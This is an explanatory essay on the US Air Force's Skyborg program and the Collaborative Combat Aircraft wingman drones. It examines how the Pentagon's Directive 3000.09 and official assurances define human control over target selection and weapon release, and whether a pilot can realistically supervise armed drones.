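# Skyborg and the debate over autonomous weapons and human control

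## What Skyborg was and what it left to the pilot

Skyborg was a US Air Force program to develop software that could fly inexpensive combat drones alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force made it a priority in 2019, tested the software on two types of drone in 2021, and then passed the work to a successor program, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which is buying uncrewed jets, or wingman drones, for fighter pilots to direct. By the end of November 2026, both CCA designs had fired a missile in a test. Officials maintain that a person decides when a wingman drone uses lethal force. How meaningful that assurance is depends on how the mission is divided between the software and the pilot.

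### One software core for many airframes

Skyborg's engineers wanted flight software that they could move from one drone to another. The Air Force Research Laboratory's program summary, *Skyborg*, describes a system portable across aircraft, modular enough to combine several applications, and adaptable to new kinds of mission. Its "autonomy core system" flew the aircraft. In Popular Science's *Skyborg's latest AI drone test is a preview of the future*, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, called portability an "audacious" goal. She explained that aircraft types handle differently, so the software has to learn each one, much as a human pilot does.

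Portability matters to the argument about control because, if the software can change while the airframe stays the same, nobody can tell from the aircraft how much it may do by itself. That depends on which software its operators have loaded and which functions they have switched on.

The Air Force also wanted the aircraft to be cheap, because it expected to lose some. *Skyborg*, an article by Davis in the service's *Airman* magazine, lists the jobs it intended for them: flying ahead of crewed aircraft to extend their sensor coverage, firing at targets that human pilots had designated, and absorbing missiles that the enemy would otherwise aim at those pilots. In July 2020, Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman won contracts that let them compete for up to $400 million of Skyborg work.

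Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, was enthusiastic about the program but, as Davis reported, considered the AI of the time fragile. A bad film recommendation does no harm, but an enemy would be trying to confound the software in a combat aircraft, and Roper thought this "very easy to do". Davis also reported the Air Force's rule that people are always "responsible for lethal decision-making". That commitment is looser than it may sound, because a commander can be responsible for a shot that no person individually approved.

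### One mission, step by step

The software first flew in late April 2021 in Florida, on a Kratos drone. On June 24 it flew an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet with a 76-foot wingspan, over California for two and a half hours. In October it flew two MQ-20s together. A full combat mission would require the drone to do much more. It would have to leave its base, join a fighter, find an enemy aircraft and shoot at it.

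Popular Science's account of the June flight begins when the software already had control of the aircraft, so it is not evidence that Skyborg automated the take-off.

The software mainly handled navigation. In June it managed what the Air Force called "basic aviation behaviors" and followed navigational commands. It also reacted to geo-fences, which are boundaries on a map that the aircraft must not cross, and kept to the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and maneuvers that the airframe can stand. It worked out how to follow its commands within these limits, but it did not choose the purpose of the flight. A geo-fence is a modest example of an arrangement that matters more later on, in which a person sets a limit in advance and the machine acts within it without further approval.

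The October test covered formation flying between two drones, but not with a crewed fighter. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the two MQ-20s exchanged messages to coordinate their flight while people at a ground station monitored both. Flying beside a crewed fighter was still an ambition when Popular Science described the June test. Penney stressed that this would be much harder, because the drone would have to react sensibly to its human teammates as well as to a fast-changing battle.

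Davis and Penney both described plans for drones to fly ahead and look for the enemy, but the published descriptions of the June and October flights list only flying skills, not searching.

Skyborg left the choice of target to people. In Davis's account, the drones would fire at targets "designated by their human wingmen", so the pilot would pick out the enemy and the drone would provide extra missiles.

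Skyborg's planners reserved the decision to release a weapon for a person. They expected the drone to carry out the steps that follow, which are passing target data to the missile, checking that the launch is safe and releasing it; Penney spoke of drones that would deploy missiles or bombs "on command". Neither Popular Science nor the laboratory reports any weapon on the 2021 flights.

On paper, Skyborg left the pilot to choose the target and decide whether to fire. Its reported flights never tested this rule about lethal decisions because they involved no software that could pick out an enemy.

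### In, on and out of the loop

People debating armed drones use three phrases for the human role, and one mission can illustrate all three. Suppose a wingman drone is flying well ahead of an F-22, a crewed stealth fighter, and detects an aircraft that its software classifies as hostile.

With a human in the loop, the drone reports an aircraft it has detected, and the pilot has to approve an attack on that aircraft before the drone fires a missile. If the radio link fails, the drone does not attack.

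With a human on the loop, the software may begin an attack without the pilot's order, and the pilot watches and can call it off. The attack goes ahead unless the pilot intervenes, even if the link is broken or the pilot is too busy with a separate fight to do so.

With a human out of the loop, the drone selects and attacks the aircraft, and no one can intervene. Someone sent it there and probably told it what kinds of aircraft to attack, but that person's role ended before the drone found this one.

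These phrases describe a step in a mission better than they describe an aircraft. In October 2021 software flew the MQ-20s while people monitored them, which is close to a human on the loop for flying. Skyborg planned to keep a human in the loop for shooting. The Air Force and its contractors now call the CCA "semi-autonomous", which means little unless one knows which step it refers to. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes weapons by who selects the target.

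Some cases fall awkwardly between the first two arrangements. A pilot who orders an attack on one particular aircraft is plainly in the loop. A pilot who authorizes attacks on any hostile aircraft inside a given area for the next ten minutes could also truthfully claim to have authorized the shot, but that pilot approved only a rule, and the software decided which aircraft it covered.

### The handover to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

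Skyborg ended when its work passed into the CCA program. The U.S. Air Force chose Anduril to build the YFQ-44A Fury prototype and General Atomics to build the YFQ-42A Vengeance prototype. Some of Skyborg's work carried over directly. General Atomics reported in *GA-ASI Marks Another Aviation First With YFQ-42A CCA Flight Testing* that it trained the YFQ-42A's autonomy core on more than five years of flights by the MQ-20.

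The idea of portable software survived too. In February 2026 the YFQ-42A flew with a program called Sidekick, which came from a different company, Collins Aerospace, and connected to the aircraft through a government reference architecture. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* describes how the crew switched on the autonomy from a ground console and a human operator then sent the aircraft commands. The company has also demonstrated push-button take-offs and landings, according to Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics Aeronautical Systems conducts first semi-autonomous flight of YFQ-42A*. A person starts the take-off and the software flies it, a step that the accounts of Skyborg do not describe.

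The new drones are inexpensive only in comparison with crewed fighters. An Air Force official said in June 2026 that they had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). An F-35A costs about $83 million, so each drone would cost roughly $28 million. The Air Force approved both designs for production the same month.

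People on the ground watched Skyborg's 2021 flights. In some later tests, pilots controlled the drones from the cockpit. Hodges (2025) reported in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* that in 2025 the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in an air combat training scenario. That October, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over Nevada. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) called the flight a first for the program. Both CCA designs flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but the fighters' pilots did not control them.

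*F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a flight in early October 2026 in which an F-22 pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, a CCA whose software carried them out through maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. This goes well beyond the navigational commands of 2021, which specified where the aircraft should fly. A tactical directive specifies what the aircraft should accomplish, and the software has to work out the flying and perhaps a good part of the tactics. The phrase "high-level" does not make clear how much control the pilot had over the simulated combat tasks.

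The Air Force also planned to bring the drones into Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, described it in September as a new chance to test how they work with crewed aircraft, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* lists progress on the autonomy software as another purpose. Both articles preview the exercise, so they show what the Air Force planned to test, not how the drones performed. The exercise's scale makes it relevant to human control, because control is much easier when one pilot directs one drone in a planned demonstration than when several crews and drones share the same airspace.

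### Who gave the order to fire

The YFQ-44A fired first, in July 2026, over the Mojave Desert. It launched an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a digital target, one that existed only as data. The missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described the shot to Breaking Defense. He said the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base and the company's Lattice software received a target track, a running estimate of an object's position and heading. An operator then ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired as instructed. By this account a human was in the loop, because a person ordered an attack on one identified target before the missile was launched. Shushnar did not say where the track came from, who had judged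 the target to be an enemy, or whether the operator was in a cockpit or on the ground. The test showed that a person's order could reach a missile, but because the target was simulated, it showed rather little about whether that person could have recognized a mistake.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "the decision to release any weapon system remains exclusively with a human operator." That is firmer than the Skyborg-era language about responsibility. But the same release quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapons programs, as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." The release does not define those parameters. The two statements are easy to reconcile if the parameters are a single target that the pilot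 has approved and the software only runs the launch procedure, but much harder if a pilot may define an area, a period and a class of target, because the software would then be choosing which aircraft to attack.

The YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 in November 2026, also at a digital target, over the Navy's China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, reports that it was the first CCA to launch a missile from an internal weapons bay. Less information is available about how the shot was controlled. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the Air Force on the preparations, in which the aircraft carried inert missiles without releasing them while testers checked that it executed "operator commands" precisely. Rogoway does not say who or what selected the target in November, or who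 gave the order to shoot. The Air Force's stated rule would require a human order for that shot too, and the mention of operator commands suggests there was one, but neither establishes what happened.

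## What Pentagon policy requires of an armed wingman drone

General White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" could mean that a pilot approves a single target or a whole class of targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits both but treats them differently. It does not ban any weapons, but it sets a standard of human judgment for the armed systems it covers and requires testing. Some weapons that select their own targets also need approval from top officials.

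### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest public version of the policy, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The sophistication of the software does not affect this classification, so a drone that took off, navigated and dodged missiles by itself would still be semi-autonomous if a person had picked everything it shot at.

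The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the three loop phrases. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, an "operator-supervised" weapon has a human on the loop, and a fully autonomous weapon has a human out of the loop. The directive classifies operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so adding a supervisor does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

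In air combat, much depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft does not qualify. A pilot therefore selects a drone's targets by ordering it to attack four particular fighters, but not by ordering it to attack any fighter of a given model.

### Judgment and testing

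Weapons in both categories must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have defended the vagueness. A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it "a flexible term", because the right level may vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without hands-on control.

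This flexibility is defensible because a crew shooting down a salvo of missiles cannot deliberate over each one. But the standard sets no minimum level of human judgment. If a commander studies an area, decides that only enemy aircraft will be in it and sends in a drone to attack whatever it finds, the commander has exercised some judgment, and an outsider would have little basis in the text for calling that judgment insufficient. The directive also does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* maintained in June 2026 that under it an operator has "always been in the loop".

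The testing requirements are more exact, and they also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. These rules are meant to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

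Testing continues after the first operational trials. Whenever the software changes, testers have to confirm that critical safety features still work.

The policy depends on offices with enough staff and money. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The office that oversees the responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

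### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and comes with a plan for testing. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials look for demonstrated results, adequate training and a completed legal review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the approval no longer covers it.

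Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said in 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work, and Breaking Defense counted the CCA among the programs still at that stage. The CCA is almost certainly past that stage now that the Air Force has approved both designs for production. The second approval is required before "fielding", which excludes tests and exercises, so the missile shots of 2026 did not by themselves require it.

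The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as they select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel.
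4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming a radar.

An exempt weapon still has to meet the human judgment standard and pass its tests and legal review. Commanders in the field also need senior approval to use it outside the exemption. The exemption for protecting crewed vehicles could matter for wingman drones, since a fighter has a person aboard. A supervised drone that shot down missiles heading for an F-22 might qualify. It would less clearly qualify if it shot at the aircraft that launched them.

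The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the human judgment standard and the testing duties still apply. Since the fiscal 2026 defense act, the Pentagon has had to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires it to give its rationale, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The committees learn of a waiver after the deputy secretary has granted it, and the provision gives them no veto.

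### What the 2023 revision changed

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the human judgment standard. The revision kept that standard, the two-stage review and the waiver. Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it was "not a major policy change". Much of what the Pentagon added was procedural. It created a flowchart to decide whether a weapon needs senior review, and a permanent working group to advise program managers and prepare the case for senior officials. It also added the AI principles it had adopted in 2020, which require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

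Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that the directive's old text had not explained how to start a review. A clearer procedure makes autonomous weapons easier to scrutinize, but also easier to approve. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

The Pentagon loosened the rules in two substantive ways. It added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and extended the exemption for defending bases to networked weapons located away from those bases.

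### One drone in four modes

Suppose a wingman drone flying well ahead of an F-22 reports several aircraft, the F-22's pilot picks one, and the drone shoots at it. In this mode the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, and it needs no senior review unless it has another mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself. The directive lets the drone's software find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the pilot, rank the ones the pilot has selected and decide when to fire. Letting software decide when to fire makes the directive looser than the Air Force's public statement that only a person decides to release a weapon. The directive is also vague about what counts as selecting a target, so a pilot who taps the only symbol on a tablet would seem to meet the requirement as fully as one who weighs the evidence.

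If the pilot approves any hostile fighter inside a marked area for ten minutes and the software picks among them, the drone is working as an autonomous weapon, because a class of targets is not a specific target group. If the mission is to attack, the drone needs both senior approvals, even if the pilot can watch and call off every shot, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. The wider reading of White's "parameters" would put the drone in this category.

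The doubtful cases are those in which a selected group of targets splits up. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Fighters scatter much faster than tanks. If the pilot selects a flight of four and they split up among other aircraft, the software has to identify the original four, and a mistake means attacking an aircraft that no one selected. The directive does not specify when a group stops being the one the pilot chose.

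The review requirements are different for self-defense. If an enemy fighter fires at the drone and the drone shoots back without waiting for the pilot, who can still intervene, it is acting as a supervised autonomous weapon. The policy exempts such weapons from senior review when they engage materiel targets to defend uncrewed vehicles. An incoming missile is clearly materiel, but a fighter with a person inside is harder to classify. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that tanks raise the same problem, and warned that in enemy territory almost any weapon could count as "defending" the vehicle that carries it. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles, this one is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. Since the Air Force wants wingman drones to fly ahead into danger, a broad reading of the exemption would let one select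 and attack targets as it crossed hostile airspace, without the senior approvals.

The 2023 directive has no rule specifically for a drone that loses its radio link. If the pilot had already selected a target, the drone can finish the attack and remain semi-autonomous, much like a fire-and-forget missile after launch. If it selects a new target while cut off, it is operating as an autonomous weapon, a mode that needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. Under a more general rule, a drone that cannot keep an attack within the intended time and area must break off or obtain more input, and without a link it can only break off. The rule does not stop a drone that is still within those limits from continuing its attack.

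The effect of a lost link on the self-defense exemption, which covers only supervised weapons, is less clear. The directive defines these as weapons designed to let operators intervene even after a failure, and it lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. Under that wording, a drone that keeps choosing targets after jamming has cut off its pilot does not qualify. Breaking Defense reached the opposite conclusion about the parallel exemption for networked defense, saying that a weapon may still fire when the network is down and no supervisor is on site. The stricter reading fits the definition better, but it would remove the exemption when the drone was most likely to need it, and Pentagon officials might well not adopt it.

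### What the Pentagon discloses

Outsiders cannot see how officials have settled any of these questions. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed senior review. After the 2023 revision, a spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* would not discuss "any particular weapon system", though another official said the new process had begun.

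The directive sets out a procedure for approving fully autonomous offensive weapons, and the Pentagon does not publish the outcomes. The directive therefore cannot support Just Security's inference that the US military does not currently authorize such weapons. Congress should know more than the public, because the defense secretary must report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

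The Air Force calls the CCA "semi-autonomous," which would put the aircraft under the first exemption if the service means the word as the directive does and the software has no autonomous attack mode.

### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue it and required a review every year afterward. The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI. It does not specify whether to keep the human judgment standard, the senior review or the exemptions.

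The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Pentagon demanded use of Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using it in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

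Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order, warning that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He added that an adversary might trigger such an incident to make the United States lose its access to foreign bases.

The 90 days ran out on September 3. No reliable report of a new directive had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice does not go to the public. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to have this command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, in initial operation by October 1, 2027.

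Congress could put the rules into law, where a defense secretary could not rewrite them. Liang compares the two versions of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill that committees approved in June. The Senate committee's version would write the human judgment standard and the existing review process into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that fail-safes allow manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. Depending on the final wording, a drone that picks new targets after losing its link might not meet the supervision requirement. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but would leave it much more discretion.

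Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* covers the House bill, H.R. 8800, only up to the floor stage and lists no final text. There were also no reliable reports by then of a compromise between the two chambers.

### Whether the software is the weapon

One proposal for the rewrite that can be applied to Skyborg comes from Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, though the decision to strike is increasingly made by the software that directs it. The paper proposes extending the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human involvement, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

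Skyborg was itself software, but the version that flew in 2021 would fall outside this definition because it selected no targets. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That might include software that only flies an armed drone to a place where it can shoot, and it would cover a lot of ordinary navigation software. The directive's categories work because they separate target selection from other functions, and the broader wording would make that distinction less clear.

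If a later version of Skyborg had been able to pick targets, an armed drone that carried it and was free to attack would already have counted as an autonomous weapon under the 2023 text, and a substantial change to Skyborg's algorithms could have required a new review. The narrower definition would also allow officials to review the software separately and track it from one aircraft to the next. That is attractive for portable software, but only if officials keep testing each combination of software and aircraft, because the same code connected to a different radar may make different mistakes in identifying what it detects.

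The CSIS definition would make more difference for software that runs somewhere other than the drone. For example, a battle-management program could pick targets and send them to several wingman drones, each of which attacks only what it receives. The drones would not meet the semi-autonomous definition, because no operator selected the targets. They would not clearly meet the autonomous definition either, because they did not select the targets themselves. Officials could treat the drones and the program as a single weapon system, but the directive does not require this, and it excludes anything that is not a weapon system. The CSIS definition would close that gap. The YFQ-44A's first missile shot did not fall into the gap because an operator ordered the attack on a target track that the drone's software had received, but it might have without that order.

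## Official promises and whether a pilot can keep them

Officials have sometimes promised that a person will be responsible for a wingman drone's use of lethal force, and sometimes that a person will decide whether to use it. A rule is enough to assign responsibility, but a real decision requires a pilot who has the time and information to make it, possibly while flying a fighter in combat.

### The assurances, from 2020 to 2026

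The Skyborg-era rule, which Davis reported in 2020, made people responsible for lethal decisions but did not guarantee that a person would approve each shot. Davis took it to mean that Skyborg would give pilots "key data" for quick decisions, not replace them.

Major General Scott Jobe, then head of plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, was more specific at a Pentagon briefing on the CCA in November 2022. According to TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, he ruled out having "this robot go out and just start shooting things", partly because he saw no path "right now" to a drone that could do so effectively while respecting American values and the law of armed conflict. Because that reason depends on the limits of current technology, the promise may not hold if the technology improves.

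In July 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, used stronger language, describing the policy as "meaningful human control of the application of force" in an interview for Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024). Many campaigners and governments want that phrase in international law, as a stricter standard than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kendall conceded that the policy left "a lot of gray space", such as how sure someone must be that a target is a threat before firing.

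In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered the directive rewritten, an unnamed Pentagon official gave the broadest assurance, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the directive also allows weapons that select their own targets. Breaking Defense pointed out that the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems have long had fully automated modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The official's statement is defensible only if "in the loop" includes anyone who orders a weapon's use or switches it on.

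After the YFQ-44A's first missile shot, the U.S. Air Force made a firmer promise, covering only the CCA, that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The Air Force can keep the promise about weapons by building the drone so that it cannot fire a missile without an order. It cannot guarantee command at all times, because an enemy can jam the radio link.

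All of these are policy statements, which later officials can change. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

### Kendall's case against waiting for a human

Kendall spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum on December 2, 2023, seven months before he described the policy as meaningful human control. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He had just received a briefing from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on fights between crewed and uncrewed fighters. He said the AI "wins routinely" because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond, Breaking Defense reported.

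Kendall's argument also counts against having a human on the loop. He accepted that people could watch what the AI was doing, but said they would lose if they tried to intervene. If he is right, a human supervisor could in practice only observe.

The argument is most convincing at close range, where both aircraft are maneuvering for a shot. Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, distinguishes such dogfights from fights beyond visual range. Both CCA designs have fired a medium-range missile, which can hit aircraft beyond the pilot's sight. In that kind of fight, a pilot may well have several seconds or more between detecting an aircraft and having to shoot. A computer's ability to react in microseconds also matters less when the drone still has to turn and the missile still has to reach its target. When defending against an incoming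 missile, however, a few tenths of a second could decide the outcome.

Kendall wanted people to remain legally accountable. "You don't enforce laws against machines, you enforce them against people," he said at the same forum, where he also dismissed the idea of a "rogue robot" that shoots at everything, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023). But in 2024 he was still asking whether the person to blame for an unlawful attack should be the user, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command. The official who spoke to NOTUS in 2026 said responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, which is harsh for an operator who had no realistic chance to prevent the attack.

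### What a pilot needs in order to supervise

To supervise a drone, a pilot needs time to decide, reliable information about the target, some understanding of the software and a way to stop it. The Department of Defense's directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

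Time may be the hardest to provide. On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the aircraft and their sensors are connected. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a "massive cognitive load" is already overwhelming operators, though he was speaking about military operations in general.

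The Air Force has not made clear how many drones one pilot will direct. Trevithick cites past proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter. If each drone needed one decision a minute, a pilot with two drones would have 30 seconds for each decision and a pilot with eight would have 7.5 seconds, even with no time set aside for flying the fighter. Decisions would probably also arrive in bursts, since several drones are likely to meet the enemy at once.

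Pilots directed two drones each in the 2025 trial with the XQ-58A Valkyrie. Hodges, writing for the Air Force, reported that the flight reduced pilot workload and improved awareness of the situation, but gave no measurements and no baseline. Two drones may well make a mission easier for a pilot but still leave that pilot busier than someone flying a simpler mission without them, so Hodges's claim is compatible with Cropsey's warning. It also does not show that a pilot could manage three drones, let alone eight. The F-15E, one of the two fighters in the trial, has a second crew member who can share the work, whereas the F-22, which is due to be the first fighter to control CCAs in service, has only a pilot.

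Cropsey's remedy is a simpler interface. He compared it to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use, and said that choosing what to shoot should be "largely intuitive". That would save time, but the pilot would also depend more on the software to filter the options before they appeared on the screen.

The information a pilot receives may be wrong. Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had listed as a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date, according to NOTUS. That case involved a building rather than an aircraft, but a pilot approving an attack would likewise be unable to correct a false "hostile" label if the label were all the pilot could see.

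People tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when better information is available, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A pilot might approve an attack on a friendly aircraft because the software marked it as an enemy, or overlook a drone heading for the wrong target because no warning appeared. Reliable software can make the problem worse, since a pilot whose drone has been right a hundred times has little reason to check the next recommendation. Hodges does not report how often the pilots in the 2025 trial questioned or overruled their drones, so the trial does not help in judging how strong the effect would be.

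Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute has focused on the opposite danger, that pilots will trust the drones too little. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) summarizes a report in which Penney argued that the drones' value in combat would depend mainly on how well they worked with people. She wanted the Air Force to involve operators early in development, keep their workload manageable, and make sure they could stay in control during chaotic battles. She also wanted pilots to have tools for understanding how the drones should perform. Those tools would also help against automation bias, because pilots would have a better idea of when to check the software if they knew where it tends to fail.

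Frequent updates would make that knowledge harder to keep. At the 2022 briefing, Jobe described reprogramming a drone's behavior between the first morning flight and the first night flight. TWZ reported that Major General Heather Pringle, then head of the Air Force Research Laboratory, hoped to "code in the morning, fly in the afternoon", or faster. Engineers could then fix a dangerous fault within hours, but pilots would have to learn the new behavior just as quickly. Testers would also have little time for the checks the directive requires after a software change.

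A pilot's power to stop an attack depends on the radio link. The Congressional Research Service notes that lethal autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they could operate where communications are degraded or blocked. Autonomy is therefore most useful to the military in conditions where a pilot may be unable to call off a mistaken attack.

### What the DARPA dogfights showed

DARPA's best-known test of AI in air combat was the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, part of a program meant to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy. According to Moscioni, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran a simulation in which software from eight companies fought one-on-one. The most advanced programs used deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions lead to success. They practiced against themselves, faster than real time and without human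 guidance. In the final event, the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The result was strong evidence that software could outmaneuver a skilled pilot in that simulation. But the simulation didn't test whether software could tell whom to attack, because the only other aircraft was always the enemy.

DARPA then tried the software on a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights for the program, including close-range fights against a crewed F-16. This was a harder test than simulation because software that exploits a simulator's simplifications may fail in real flight. But the safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off without a radio link and had only one aircraft to watch, whereas a CCA's supervisor may be flying a different aircraft some distance away.

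The X-62A has since moved closer to finding opponents on its own. According to a headline listed with Rogoway's article, it used an infrared search-and-track pod to intercept a T-38 jet playing the enemy. An exercise with an assigned opponent leaves out much of the problem of telling friend from foe.

In the DARPA plan that Moscioni quotes, a person might set the strategy, select and rank the targets and choose the weapon, while the software handled the maneuvers and the details of the engagement. If the AI wins because it reacts faster during maneuvers, a pilot could choose the target and leave the maneuvering to the software. Kendall's argument is therefore a good reason to automate maneuvering, but a much weaker reason to let software choose the target.

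### The crash of April 2026

A more basic kind of software caused the CCA program's crash on April 6, 2026, when a YFQ-42A came down shortly after take-off in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured no one. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. Such an error can make an autopilot move the control surfaces too much or too little. The company changed the software, and flights resumed by May 21.

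Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that this autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software that carries out an operator's directions. The crash is therefore poor evidence about how well the drone would choose or track a target, but it does show that a drone can fail dangerously even if a person approves every missile shot.

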